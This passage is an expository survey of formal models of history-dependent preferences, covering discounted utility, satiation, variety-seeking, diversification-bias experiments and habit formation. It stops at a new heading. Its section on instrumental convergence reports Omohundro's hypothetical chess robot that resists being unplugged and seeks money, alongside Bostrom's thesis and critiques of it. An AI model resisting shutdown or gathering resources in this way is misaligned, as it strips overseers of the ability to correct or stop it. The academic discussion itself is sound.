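# History-dependent preferences, satiation and novelty in formal models of agents

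## Preferences over histories: the basic ideas

An agent, which may be a person, a robot or a program, has history-dependent preferences when what it wants next depends on what has already happened. For example, a hungry person wants a plate of pasta badly, wants a second, identical plate much less, and may turn down a third. Boredom, habit and a liking for variety also make preferences depend on the past. Economists have modeled such preferences since the 1950s, philosophers argue over whether they are rational, and computer scientists give learning programs something similar by rewarding them for finding new things.

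A formal model of the hungry diner needs a record of the past, a ranking of possible futures, and a way for the record to change the ranking. Many standard models lack the third component.

### Histories, policies and expected utility

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that alternately observes and acts. A history is the resulting sequence o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on, where each o is an observation and each a an action. It may run up to the present or over the agent's whole life. The observation history is enough for goals that concern only what the agent observes, but goals that also concern what it does require the full action-observation history.

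A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history the agent might face. "Order pasta, unless you had it yesterday" is part of one. A policy can depend on the past even when the agent's preferences do not. A driver who remembers a flooded bridge uses that memory as evidence about which road to take, but still wants to get home quickly. A diner who skips pasta after having it yesterday has learned nothing new about pasta, but wants it less because of having eaten it.

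*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) formally defines this second kind of dependence, using histories of past states and consumption. It starts with a ranking of pairs, each consisting of a history h and a plan for what follows. Given h, plan f is at least as good as plan g exactly when (h, f) ranks at least as high as (h, g). Preferences are history-dependent if two different histories lead to different rankings of the same plans. Ranking pairs also allows comparisons between pasts, such as between the same plan after a traumatic history and after a happy one.

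A utility function represents a ranking by giving better options higher numbers. Only the order of the numbers matters when there is no risk, but under risk the gaps between them matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to measure those gaps with an example about holidays. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The lottery's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, this is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, so Bangkok's utility is also 3/4.

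For an agent acting over time, the outcomes can be whole histories. In a given environment, each policy determines how likely each history is, so the policy's expected utility is the sum over all histories h of P(h | policy) × u(h).

### Snapshots, sums and whole sequences

The preferences that u can represent depend on what it takes as input. The narrowest choice is a momentary state, which describes the world at one time. If u scores only the final state, two histories that end in the same state get the same score, however much they differ before then.

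Economists more often use time-separable utility, a sum of per-period utilities that each depend only on what happens in that period. The standard version is the discounted-utility model, which Paul Samuelson introduced in a five-page article in 1937:

U = u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …

Here c₀ is consumption now, c₁ is consumption one period later, and δ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that gives later periods less weight. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, report that economists adopted the formula almost at once, though Samuelson had called the assumption that people maximise such a sum "completely arbitrary".

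In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans derived the model from axioms, which made it look better founded than he thought it was. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) restates the two most important axioms. Under the first, trade-offs between today and tomorrow do not depend on what comes later. Under the second, stationarity, if two programmes of consumption begin with the same item, dropping that item and moving everything else one period earlier does not change the preference between them.

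The model implies that a person's choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight should not depend on whether they ate Italian food last night. Neither of the model's founders believed this of real people. Samuelson wrote in 1952 that yesterday's wine could be expected to affect today's trade-off between wine and milk, and Koopmans saw no clear reason why goods should interact only within a single period.

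Three days of hot drinks are enough to break the formula. Suppose someone prefers tea, coffee, tea both to tea every day and to coffee every day. Let T and C be the fixed values of a day with tea and a day with coffee. The discounted sums are:

| Sequence | Total utility |
|---|---|
| tea, coffee, tea | T + δC + δ²T |
| tea, tea, tea | T + δT + δ²T |
| coffee, coffee, coffee | C + δC + δ²C |

The top two rows differ only on the second day, so the top row is larger only if C is greater than T. The top and bottom rows differ only on the first and third days, so the top row is larger only if T is greater than C. These conditions contradict each other for any positive discount factor.

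Letting the values vary with the date, so that coffee is better on day two and tea on the other days, makes the sum work for the three sequences above. The sum still fails if the same person also prefers coffee, tea, coffee to coffee every day, as someone who likes a change presumably would, because tea would then have to be both better and worse than coffee on day two. A sum of separate days can't represent these preferences because the value of the second day's drink depends on the drinks around it.

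A utility function over whole histories can easily represent a preference for variety. If u counts the changes of drink, tea-coffee-tea and coffee-tea-coffee each score 2, and the two sequences with no change score 0. A utility function can represent any complete ranking of the eight possible sequences that has no cycles, because the sequences can be numbered in order from worst to best.

This freedom requires memory. Bowling and colleagues point out that one can always turn a utility over histories into a reward for each step, by setting the reward to the amount that the step adds to u. For the drinker, coffee after tea earns 1 and coffee after coffee earns 0, so calculating the reward requires remembering yesterday's cup. In general, it can require remembering the entire past. An agent's preference memory is the part of the past that one must keep to know what the agent now prefers. For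 the drinker, it is a single cup.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary preferences break the time-separable model in this way. Frederick and colleagues describe a questionnaire by George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec about how to spend five Saturday nights. When every other dinner was at home, 89 per cent of respondents put a fancy French dinner on the third weekend rather than the first. When both schedules also had a lobster dinner on the fifth weekend, only 51 per cent did. Discounted utility predicts no shift, because the lobster dinner was common to both schedules. The dinners were imaginary, which is a reason for caution about the exact figures. But Frederick and colleagues add that people who make such choices do not see them as mistakes even after someone points out the pattern, and Frederick and colleagues find no compelling reason why these people should.

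### Five things that pass for boredom

"I'm bored of this" can describe several different conditions, and they need different mathematics.

The simplest idea is diminishing marginal utility, which means that each extra unit of something adds less value within a single period. If the utility of an amount c is its square root, the first unit adds 1 and the second adds about 0.41. A time-separable function can represent this, including the lower value of a second plate of pasta if a whole meal counts as one period. Diminishing marginal utility also gives people a reason to spread consumption out, since an extra unit is worth most in a period when they have little. But it cannot explain why a lobster dinner on the fifth weekend should affect the value of a French dinner on the first.

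Satiation can also carry over from one period to the next and then fade. Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, give the example of a rich dinner after a heavy lunch. Their satiation model tracks a satiation level y. Consuming an amount x yields v(y + x) − v(y), where v is a utility function. The level then becomes γ(y + x), where γ is the fraction of satiation, between 0 and 1, that remains in the next period. If v is the square root, γ is one half, and y starts at 0, a first meal of one unit is worth 1. A second meal in the next period is worth about 0.52. If the diner skips a period first, it is worth about 0.62, and after a long enough wait its value returns to nearly 1.

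The line between these two cases depends partly on how finely one divides time. As Baucells and Sarin note, a slice of cake now and another a few seconds later should be worth about the same as two slices at once. Discounted utility gets this wrong if a new period happens to begin between the slices, because it values the second slice as though the first had never existed. In the satiation model γ is close to 1 over such short gaps, and the two slices together come to v(2), as they should. (Habit pulls the other way: past consumption of sushi or classical music can raise the value of having more.)

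A taste for variety is a preference for mixing options that the agent would not mix if it valued each one alone. Satiation can produce this taste, and so can a liking for change itself, like that of the drinker whose utility rises with the number of changes. *A Taste for Variety* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Karos and Lehrer, 2024) models it by letting the payoff from an action fall with the share of past periods in which the agent chose that action. In the basic model, a meal from a year ago weighs as much as yesterday's, so a pause from an action raises its payoff only by lowering that share.

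Boredom can also come from having nothing left to find out. A detective story loses much of its interest once the reader knows who the murderer is, and a month without detective stories does not restore it unless the reader forgets. Designers of learning programs imitate this interest with a novelty bonus, which is extra reward for observations that are new or that the program predicts badly. The bonus shrinks as the observations become familiar. The relevant part of the agent's history is what it has learned, and how much it has consumed may not matter at all.

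Finally, a person's preferences may themselves change. Someone may stop liking coffee in middle age regardless of how much they have drunk. Frederick and colleagues distinguish this from habit and similar effects, which they think are better understood as links between consumption at different times than as a utility function that changes with the date. The diner who refuses a third plate has the same preferences as before in this sense, because they would have said while still hungry that three plates were too many. Haskell's dynamic consistency axiom requires this sort of agreement over time. If one continuation will be at least as good as another in every state that might come next, it must be at least as good now. A person whose tastes have changed may disagree with their old plans. The two cases can still look much the same to an observer, since both people have stopped ordering something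 they used to order.

### Coherence

An agent's preferences are coherent if they satisfy the axioms that let one represent the agent as maximising expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic set in the 1940s. Bowling and colleagues apply it to lotteries over histories, with A, B and C standing for any such lotteries:

- Completeness: the agent finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both.
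- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a mixture of A with C is at least as good as a mixture of B with C in the same proportions.

Preferences satisfy all four rules exactly when there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the same order. A common defence of transitivity is that an agent who violates it can be money-pumped, which means it can be led through a series of trades, each acceptable to it, that leaves it with a sure loss it could have avoided. Completeness is more controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to rank every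 pair of options, though most decision theorists want the gaps to be fillable without breaking the other rules.

Frederick and colleagues call the independence axiom analogous to, but fundamentally different from, the assumption that ruled out tea, coffee, tea. The axiom concerns outcomes that exclude each other. If a coin lands heads, the prize for tails never arrives, so it arguably should not affect the value of the prize for heads. But someone who has tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday gets both, so the tea may affect how much they value the coffee. Someone who likes variety can therefore violate Koopmans's conditions while satisfying all four axioms of coherence.

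### Instrumental convergence and four questions

Coherence does not determine which goals an agent has, but some writers argue that very different goals lead to similar behaviour. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracted the tendency. His example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a robot that values only winning chess games. It cannot win while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people unplugging it. It also has a reason to acquire money, which would buy it chess books and tutors. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some means, including survival and preserving one's present goals, are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range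 of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Writers still disagree about how much this thesis predicts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is such a means, but doubts that it predicts much without information about the agent's goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal defences nor the mathematical theorems establish a version of the thesis strong enough to support the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI.

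Omohundro's chess robot wants to win as many games as possible, and its goal values the thousandth win no less than the first. Agents that can get bored or have enough of something raise four questions that this robot does not. Can a utility function over whole histories represent all such wants? If so, what does the demand for coherent preferences still rule out? Do most goals still favour gaining resources and control when an agent can have enough, or when it cares about how an outcome is reached as well as the outcome itself? And can anyone distinguish between an agent whose goal has changed and one with a fixed goal that refers to the past?

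## Two meals, every day: a formal taste for variety

The agent in the model of Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues chooses one action every day, without end, from a short list. They compare it to Phil Connors, the hero of the film *Groundhog Day*, who relives the same day in a small town until its few amusements depress him. Each action a has a fixed basic payoff u(a). What the agent gets from it on a particular day is

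(1 − γφ(a)) × u(a)

Here φ(a) is the share of past days on which the agent chose a. The number γ, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how much repetition lowers an action's payoff. An action that the agent has chosen every day so far is worth nothing today if γ is 1, and half its basic payoff if γ is one half.

Their main example has two actions, say eating porridge and eating curry, with basic payoffs of 1 and 10. The diner's preference memory is small, since the numbers of past porridges and past curries are enough to work out what either meal is worth today.

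### The greedy diner and the planner

A greedy diner eats whichever meal is worth more today. Let γ be 1. On day one curry is worth 10, so the diner has curry. On day two curry is worth nothing, because every meal so far was curry, so the diner has porridge and gets 1. On day three each meal has a share of one half, so curry is worth 5 and porridge 0.5, and the diner has curry again. The diner keeps choosing curry for the next eight days, although its payoff drops to 3.33 on day four, 2 on day six and 1 on day eleven. By day twelve the diner has had ten curries and one porridge, and both meals are worth 10/11.

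The shares stay close to that point. If curry is worth more than porridge, the diner eats it and its share rises. If it is worth less, the diner eats porridge and the share of curry falls. The shares therefore settle where the payoffs are equal. With x as the share of curry, this means

10(1 − x) = 1 − (1 − x), so x = 10/11.

Each meal of either kind then yields 10/11, about 0.91. The diner gets less per meal than the basic payoff of porridge, even though a dish with a basic payoff of 10 is available.

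A planner instead picks the long-run share x that gives the highest average. A fraction x of the meals are curries worth 10(1 − x), and a fraction 1 − x are porridges worth x. The average is

10x(1 − x) + (1 − x)x = 11x(1 − x).

This is largest when x is one half, where it equals 2.75. Curry is then worth 5 each time the planner eats it, and porridge 0.5. The planner eats porridge on half of all days, even though curry would be worth ten times as much on those days.

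The greedy diner goes wrong by considering only the next meal. A curry today also raises the share of curry on later days, which slightly lowers the value of each later curry. Over the long run, these losses add up to 10x for every extra curry, so its full contribution is 10(1 − x) − 10x, the slope of 10x(1 − x). At the even split, an extra curry adds 5 and takes 5 from later ones, but at the greedy share of 10/11 it adds 0.91 and takes 9.09. Overusing porridge causes the same kind of loss, but only a tenth as large for the same share, so most of the loss from greed comes from the better dish.

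Planning takes several days to produce a lasting advantage. A diner who alternates meals, starting with curry, has a total of 22.3 after six days, while the greedy diner has 23.8. The alternating diner is ahead from day seven onward.

The cost of greed also depends on γ. These figures come from the formulas of Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues:

| γ | Greedy share of curry | Greedy average | Best fixed share of curry | Best fixed average |
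|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 100% | 5.50 | 100% | 5.50 |
| 0.7 | 100% | 3.00 | 68% | 3.81 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 1.00 | 55% | 3.05 |
| 1 | 91% | 0.91 | 50% | 2.75 |

Up to 0.45, both the planner and the greedy diner eat only curry. Between 0.45 and 0.9, the planner mixes the two meals, while the greedy diner still eats only curry.

It would be hard to infer either diner's tastes from their orders. When γ is 1, the greedy diner orders ten curries for each porridge, which matches the ratio of the basic payoffs. But with two meals, the planner's best split is even whatever the basic payoffs are, because the payoffs only multiply x(1 − x). An observer who saw the planner alternate might well conclude that the planner liked both dishes equally.

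### Averages that never settle

The planner need not keep the shares fixed. Suppose that after three opening meals (porridge, curry, porridge) the diner has three days of curry, six of porridge, twelve of curry and so on, with each block as long as all the days before it combined. The share of curry to date then swings between one third and two thirds forever. When γ is 1, the average payoff to date rises to about 3.23 by the end of each long curry block and falls to about 1.85 by the end of each long porridge block.

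The running average for the blocks never settles, so whether they beat a steady 2.75 depends on how we score that average. We could use its lower limit, the lowest level it keeps coming back to, which is 1.85, or its upper limit, the highest such level, which is 3.23. A plan with fixed long-run shares scores the same either way.

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that no plan does better under the lower limit than the best plan with fixed shares. Under the upper limit, another plan does better whenever the best fixed-share plan mixes actions with different basic payoffs. Their proof starts from a fixed-share plan and repeatedly swaps a curry with a later porridge, which moves porridge towards the beginning and curry towards the end. The early porridge keeps the share of curry low, which raises the payoff from the later curries. If γ is 0.45 or less, the best fixed-share plan contains only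 curry, so there is nothing to swap.

The upper limit is hard to defend as a standard for an endless life, because it reflects only the peaks, even though the troughs last longer each time. It makes more sense for a diner who knows when the meals will stop. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues show that the best possible average over a fixed number of days approaches the best upper limit as that number grows. A diner who knows the last day does better by eating more of the porridge early and saving curry for later.

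They also consider a diner who discounts the future and whose memory of past meals fades, so that yesterday's curry counts for more than last year's. For this diner, the best fixed-share average of 2.75 is arbitrarily close to optimal if memory fades slowly enough and the diner is patient enough given how fast it fades. An impatient diner behaves greedily. Slow fading also matters, because a diner who remembered only yesterday's meal could alternate dishes and get the full 10 and the full 1 on successive days, for an average of about 5.5. The shares would be the same as the planner's, but the order of the meals would now affect the average.

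In the basic model the order of past meals has no effect on what a meal is worth. Dolgopolov, Karos and Lehrer (2026), in *History-dependent Preferences*, make this explicit with axioms about pairs, such as coffee after one history and tea after another. Two axioms hold together exactly when only the shares of past choices matter:

- Reordering a history does not change how desirable an option is after it.
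- Repeating the whole history does not change this either.

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also take as an axiom that the desirability of coffee does not depend on which other drinks filled the remaining days. Under their consistency axiom, if coffee after one history is at least as good as tea after another, it must remain so when a coffee is added to the first history and a tea to the second. Together with some milder conditions, these axioms lead to their payoff formula.

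The reordering axiom is the least plausible one for food. It implies that someone who ate ten porridges and then ten curries wants curry as much as someone who ate the curries first.

### Satiation that fades

The satiation model of Baucells and Sarin drops this assumption, since it counts enjoyment as the utility that a meal adds on top of a satiation level that fades over time. Take square-root utility, one-unit portions and a carry-over of one half again. A diner who eats the same dish for three days, rests for two and then returns to it has the following week:

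| Day | Satiation level at the start | Eats the dish? | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | yes | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.75 | yes | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.88 | no | 0 |
| 5 | 0.44 | no | 0 |
| 6 | 0.22 | yes | 0.64 |

Without the rest, the meal on day six would have yielded only 0.42. But the rest wasn't worthwhile, because the two missed meals would together have added about 0.86 and the break improved the next one by only 0.22. A break from a dish is worthwhile if the diner can eat something else in the meantime. Suppose there are two equally good dishes, and eating one causes no satiation with the other. A diner who alternates between them eventually gets about 0.58 every day, compared with about 0.41 for one who sticks to a single dish.

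Choosing the better option each day also gives a lower total here than planning ahead, but the gap is much smaller than it was with the curry. Baucells and Sarin consider a ten-day choice between a good A, which satiates and is also slightly habit-forming, and a good B, which is neither. Someone who takes the better option each day picks A ten times, for a total of 3.91. The best of the 1,024 possible sequences is A B A B A B A A A A, with a total of 4.16. On day two, B yields 0.29 when A would have yielded 0.42, but A then yields 0.54 on day three instead of 0.39. Strict alternation is the fourth-best sequence, with a total of 4.12, so a simple rule achieves most of the possible gain.

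Choosing greedily loses about 6 per cent in this example and about two thirds in the curry example with γ at 1, mainly because of how long past choices matter. Here, only a fifth of the satiation from good A lasts into the next period, so having too much of A does harm for only a day or two. In the basic frequency model, every curry the diner has eaten continues to count indefinitely.

A satiation level cannot be observed, so a modeler might be able to adjust it to fit almost any behaviour. Axioms help by specifying which patterns of preference the model allows. *On the Axiomatization of the Satiation and Habit Formation Utility Models* (He, Dyer and Butler, 2013) bases a general model of satiation and habit on a condition called shifted difference independence.

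The satiation model shows why a shift is a natural idea. Monday's meal changes the immediate gain from a second portion on Tuesday only by moving the starting point. If Monday leaves a satiation level of 0.5, the second portion adds v(2.5) − v(1.5), where v is the utility function. A diner with no satiation would gain the same amount by going from 1.5 portions to 2.5. This match would fail if Monday affected Tuesday in some other way.

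The general model of He, Dyer and Butler includes many earlier formulas as special cases, and it reduces to satiation alone or habit alone. Linear rules for how the past carries over require extra conditions. Evidence against a constant rate of fading could therefore count against those conditions and leave the general model intact. Puig (2023), in *Taste for variety*, models satiation and recovery as independent processes, whereas in the model of Baucells and Sarin a single number determines both how far satiation builds up and how quickly it wears off.

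Applying these models to real people is harder. Baucells and Zhao (2020) observe in *Everything in Moderation* that economists widely regard time-separable preferences as unrealistic but find them difficult to abandon. One reason they give is that nobody knew how to measure a person's initial satiation or how fast it decays.

### Choosing snacks in advance

The planners in these models know exactly how satiated they will be, whereas real people have to guess. *Diversification Bias* (Read and Loewenstein, 1995) describes a 1990 experiment by Itamar Simonson in which people chose three snacks to eat on three specific days. Of those who chose all three in advance, 64 per cent picked three different snacks, compared with 9 per cent of those who chose each snack on the day.

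Read and Loewenstein repeated the experiment with 378 students in 16 undergraduate classes that met once a week. The six snacks included Snickers bars, tortilla chips and peanuts. They scored each student's variety from 1 (the same snack three times) to 3 (three different snacks). The average was 2.27 among students who chose all three snacks in the first week and 1.61 among those who chose week by week.

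This gap does not by itself show that anyone made a mistake. People who are unsure what they like might sensibly spread their bets, or use the three weeks to try things out. Those who choose week by week might want variety but forget what they had last time. Read and Loewenstein tested each possibility with separate groups:

- Some students tasted every snack before choosing in advance, which should have reduced their uncertainty. They still averaged 2.29.
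- Others knew that they would get a sample of everything straight after choosing, so they had less reason to experiment. They averaged 2.14, which was not significantly lower.
- Some of those choosing week by week knew from the start that there would be three choices and could see their earlier ones. They averaged 1.66, about the same as students without the reminder.

The students' later wishes are better evidence of a mistake. In the second and third weeks, the experimenters asked those who had chosen in advance whether they would now prefer a different snack. Of the 37 who ever did, 31 wanted changes that reduced their variety. With six snacks to choose from, random changes would more often have increased it. The true number with regrets may have been higher, because the students had to eat their original picks anyway and so had little to gain from admitting to a poor choice.

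Read and Loewenstein think that people mentally shrink the time between snacks. In the satiation model, this means applying the carry-over that would be right for snacks eaten an hour apart, even though the carry-over after a week is close to zero. The order of the choices fits this explanation. Among students who picked two of one snack and one of another, 65 per cent of those choosing in advance put the single snack in the middle, as though they expected to enjoy a snack less if they had eaten the same one the week before. Only 28 per cent of those choosing week by week did so.

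In a follow-up, 122 graduate students chose imaginary snacks. When they chose first for three consecutive days and then for three consecutive weeks, their average variety fell from 2.32 for the days to 1.90 for the weeks. When they chose for the weeks first, the averages did not differ significantly (2.17 for the weeks and 2.22 for the days). People seem to know that a week is long enough for satiation to fade, but they do not apply this knowledge unless something draws their attention to the interval.

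Choosing things as a set seems to encourage variety on its own, so poor forecasts of satiation are probably not the whole explanation. On Halloween in 1993, Read and Loewenstein offered children a choice of two similar chocolate bars. All 13 children who took two bars at one house took one of each. Of the 25 who took one bar at each of two neighbouring houses, 12 ended up with one of each. The choices at the two houses were less than a minute apart, and the children ate nothing in between, so they had the same reasons to expect satiation either way. The experiment was small, and children were assigned to groups roughly, by which way they were walking. But Maimaran (2020), in *Children's Variety Seeking in Food Choices*, also found that children aged four to nine chose more variety when they picked everything on one day than when they picked over several days. *Which Is Better* (2001) reports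 that participants choosing two audio tracks to hear one after the other were more likely to choose high-variety sets when they chose both at once, although they enjoyed low-variety sets most.

People can also make the opposite mistake. Baucells and Sarin cite evidence that hungry shoppers buy too much food because they expect to stay hungry. In their example, a shopper spends a budget of 100 on ten days' supply of two goods, only one of which satiates. A shopper who forecasts satiation accurately spends 25 on the satiating good and gets a total utility of 18.2. One who ignores satiation spends 50 on it and expects a total utility of 22.4, but gets 17.0.

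The hungry shopper underestimates satiation, and the student choosing snacks for three weeks overestimates it. Both treat a temporary state as if it would last. Which mistake matters more depends on the time between meals. With a week between snacks, little satiation remains, so someone who takes their favourite every time may be choosing well.

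## A consumer with habits: how much of the past a preference must remember

Satiation lowers the value of having more, whereas a habit lets the past raise the standard by which a person judges the present. Someone who gets a raise enjoys it for a while and then comes to see the new salary as normal.

Economists usually model this with a habit stock, a number that summarises past consumption. In the version that Haskell uses, the stock z changes each period according to

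new z = αz + (1 − α)c

where c is consumption this period and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old habit that survives. There are two common formulas for what c is then worth. The additive form is u(c − z), which depends on how far consumption exceeds the habit. The ratio form is u(c/z). Suppose that α is one half and that someone who has long consumed 100 a year moves up to 120 for four years and then goes back to 100:

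| Year | Habit stock | Consumption | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 110 | 120 | 10 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 115 | 120 | 5 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 117.5 | 120 | 2.5 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 118.75 | 100 | −18.75 | 0.84 |

The 100 in year 5 used to be normal, but it now falls well short of the standard.

The additive form often rules out year 5. Angoshtari, Yu and Yuan (2024), in *Optimal consumption under loss-averse multiplicative habit-formation*, explain that economists commonly pair it with a utility function that becomes infinitely steep as the difference between consumption and habit approaches zero. Consumption must then stay at or above the habit, and the person must start with enough wealth to sustain this. The ratio form allows consumption to fall below the habit.

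### How far back a habit reaches

Some models compare this year's consumption only with last year's. Naryshkin and Davison (2018), in *Utility Function and Optimum Consumption in the models with Habit Formation*, show how badly this can go. With the ratio form, logarithmic utility and no discounting, total utility over N years is

log(c₁/c₀) + log(c₂/c₁) + … + log(c_N/c_{N−1}) = log c_N − log c₀

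because everything in between cancels. The best plan is to spend next to nothing until the last year and then spend everything. In their simulations of someone with a million dollars to spend over 20 years, a one-year memory produced large jumps in the first and last years. A longer memory of M years distorted the first M and the last M. Consumption followed a smooth path only when the consumer remembered every past year. (Short memories remain in use: *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?* (2026), which fits a habit model to household data, keeps one past period.)

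The habit stock depends on consumption in every past year, but the consumer doesn't need to remember each year separately. The old stock and this year's consumption are enough to calculate the new stock.

*Foundations of Intrinsic Habit Formation* (Rozen, 2010) gives axioms for the additive form. A person who satisfies them acts as if maximising a discounted sum of u(consumption minus a weighted sum of past consumption). The weights are positive and add up to at most 1. According to Rozen's working paper (2008), they shrink geometrically the further back the consumption was, and an observer can recover them from the person's choices.

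The main idea behind the axioms is weaning. Suppose past consumption has set a standard of 100. An extra 100 today would offset it but also raise tomorrow's standard, so the person would need some extra consumption tomorrow as well. A person has habits of this kind when exactly one stream of extra consumption makes them rank all plans as they would with a weaker habit.

The weights determine whether the stream of compensation shrinks towards zero. If the standard keeps half its level each period and adds a quarter of that period's consumption, the weights add up to one half and the compensation runs 100, 75, 56, 42 and so on towards zero. If it adds half of consumption instead, the weights add up to 1 and the person needs an extra 100 every period, forever. Rozen's supplement to the article (2010) covers both cases. The stock in the table above belongs to the second case, since its weights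 add up to 1 whatever the value of α.

### Adding the habit to the state

Economists and engineers usually solve planning problems by working backwards from the last period. They find the best action for each state in that period, then use those results for the period before, and so on. This works only if the state contains everything that affects the available choices and their value. Savings alone are not enough for a person with habits, because two people with the same savings should plan differently if one is used to living on 20,000 a year and the other on 60,000.

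The standard remedy is to add the habit stock to the state. The person's preferences then depend on the past only through wealth and habit, and ordinary backward planning works again. Angoshtari and colleagues reduce these two variables to one, the ratio of wealth to habit. They can do this because, under the ratio form, doubling someone's wealth, habit and planned spending leaves every ratio of consumption to habit unchanged.

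In these models the economist decides in advance that a habit stock is what matters. Haskell instead starts from the preferences and works out what a planner has to remember.

### When two histories count as one

Haskell's method is to merge histories that make no difference to the agent. Two histories of the same length merge if they meet three conditions:

- They end in the same physical state, such as the same weather.
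- Every plan for the future has the same value after one as after the other.
- If the same consumption and the same next state follow both, the two longer histories also merge.

For example, if an additive habit starts at 0 and α is one half, consuming 4 and then 2 leaves a habit of 2, and so does consuming 0 and then 4. The two histories merge, because nothing that happens later can distinguish them.

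The third condition is not redundant. One history might make tomorrow better if it rains and worse by the same amount if it is sunny, while another does the reverse. If rain and sun are equally likely, each plan can have the same value today after either history, but by tomorrow the person will care which history it was.

The groups of merged histories make up the agent's preference memory. Haskell proves that this is the smallest memory that, together with the physical state, supports step-by-step evaluation. Any other summary that works must also separate any histories that this rule separates.

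The proof rests on six axioms and a technical assumption about risk. Two of the axioms say that the ranking of history-plan pairs is complete, transitive and continuous, and a third ties the last period's preferences to a given final utility. The other three do more to shape the result:

- Dynamic consistency, which makes today's preferences agree with tomorrow's, lets a planner replace the whole future with a list of numbers, one for the value of each state that might come next.
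- Weak separability says that the ranking of risky prospects for tomorrow's utility does not depend on what the person consumes today. Earlier consumption may still affect it.
- Compensated monotonicity says that consuming more today is better if tomorrow's utility stays the same. The proviso is there because a large dinner may raise tomorrow's standard.

Without dynamic consistency, working backwards would fail even if the state included more of the past. The method assumes that tomorrow's self will choose what today's self wants for tomorrow. Someone who plans to skip dessert and then always orders it violates that assumption.

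The results cover only a finite number of periods, finitely many physical states, and consumption between zero and a fixed maximum. Continuity applies to the past as well as the future, so a tiny change in what someone once consumed cannot cause a jump in value. Backward planning also requires that the available choices depend only on the enlarged state and vary continuously with it. If two histories leave the same habit but different savings, the planner has to track savings too. Haskell leaves infinite horizons with limited memory to later work.

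Preference memory can also contain beliefs. In one of Haskell's examples, a person's anxiety rises after a disaster and falls in normal times. The anxiety serves as their estimate of the chance of another disaster and also makes life less pleasant in itself. If the person becomes cautious, their behaviour may not reveal whether the estimate or the unpleasantness is responsible. Haskell gives extra conditions under which the memory splits into a belief part and a taste part, but the split depends partly on the modeller's choices.

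### Three diners and thirty meals

The merging rule works as well for a short menu as for amounts of consumption. Suppose a diner eats either porridge or curry on each of 30 days.

The first diner objects only to having the same dish three times running. Each meal is worth 1, except that the third and later meals in a run are worth 0. The histories "curry, curry, porridge" and "porridge, curry, porridge" merge, because each ends in a single porridge and either dish would be worth 1 next. "Curry, porridge, porridge" stays separate, because another porridge would be worth 0. The diner has to remember the last dish and whether the run has reached two, which makes four possibilities from the third day onwards. On the last day there are only three, because with one meal left, either dish is worth 1 after a single porridge or a single curry.

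The second diner follows the frequency model, in which only the shares of past meals matter, so all histories with the same number of curries can be treated as one. Histories with different numbers must be kept separate because they make today's curry worth different amounts. On day 30, the diner has eaten 29 past meals, so there are 30 possible curry counts, from 0 to 29. If the diner doesn't know the date, they need both running counts.

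The third diner has an arbitrary utility function that assigns an unrelated number to every complete sequence of 30 meals. The diner could treat two histories as the same only if every possible way of continuing them led to equal values. In general, no two histories meet this condition, so the diner has to remember every meal in order.

Adding up the days gives the number of situations that each diner must tell apart when choosing:

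| What the diner cares about | What to remember | Situations over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| No dish three times running | Last dish and length of run, up to two | 114 |
| Share of past meals | Number of curries so far | 465 |
| Anything at all | Every meal in order | 1,073,741,823 |

These numbers give a rough measure of how much a history-dependent model rules out. The first model implies that each plan has the same value to the diner after any two histories that end in the same way. An experimenter could test this by serving two different sequences that both end in a single porridge and then offering the same choices. A strict preference for curry after one and for porridge after the other would refute the model. The third model passes any such test, since any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories. Saying that an agent has such a function therefore tells us very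 little unless we also specify how much of the past it uses.

The measure needs some care when the memory is a continuous quantity. Suppose a diner's curry habit follows the updating rule with α at one half, counting curry as 1 and porridge as 0. The memory is a single number, but every sequence of meals produces a different value, just as every string of binary digits gives a different fraction. Strictly speaking, this diner has as many situations to tell apart as the third diner. Yet a meal from ten days ago changes the number by less than a thousandth, so if differences that small don't matter, the last ten meals are enough. A sensible comparison therefore considers how many numbers the agent must keep and how precisely, as well as how many histories remain distinct.

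Memory size also doesn't measure how strange the preferences are in other respects. Someone with no preference memory could still rank a thousand dishes in a bizarre order.

### Tasks that a Markov reward cannot express

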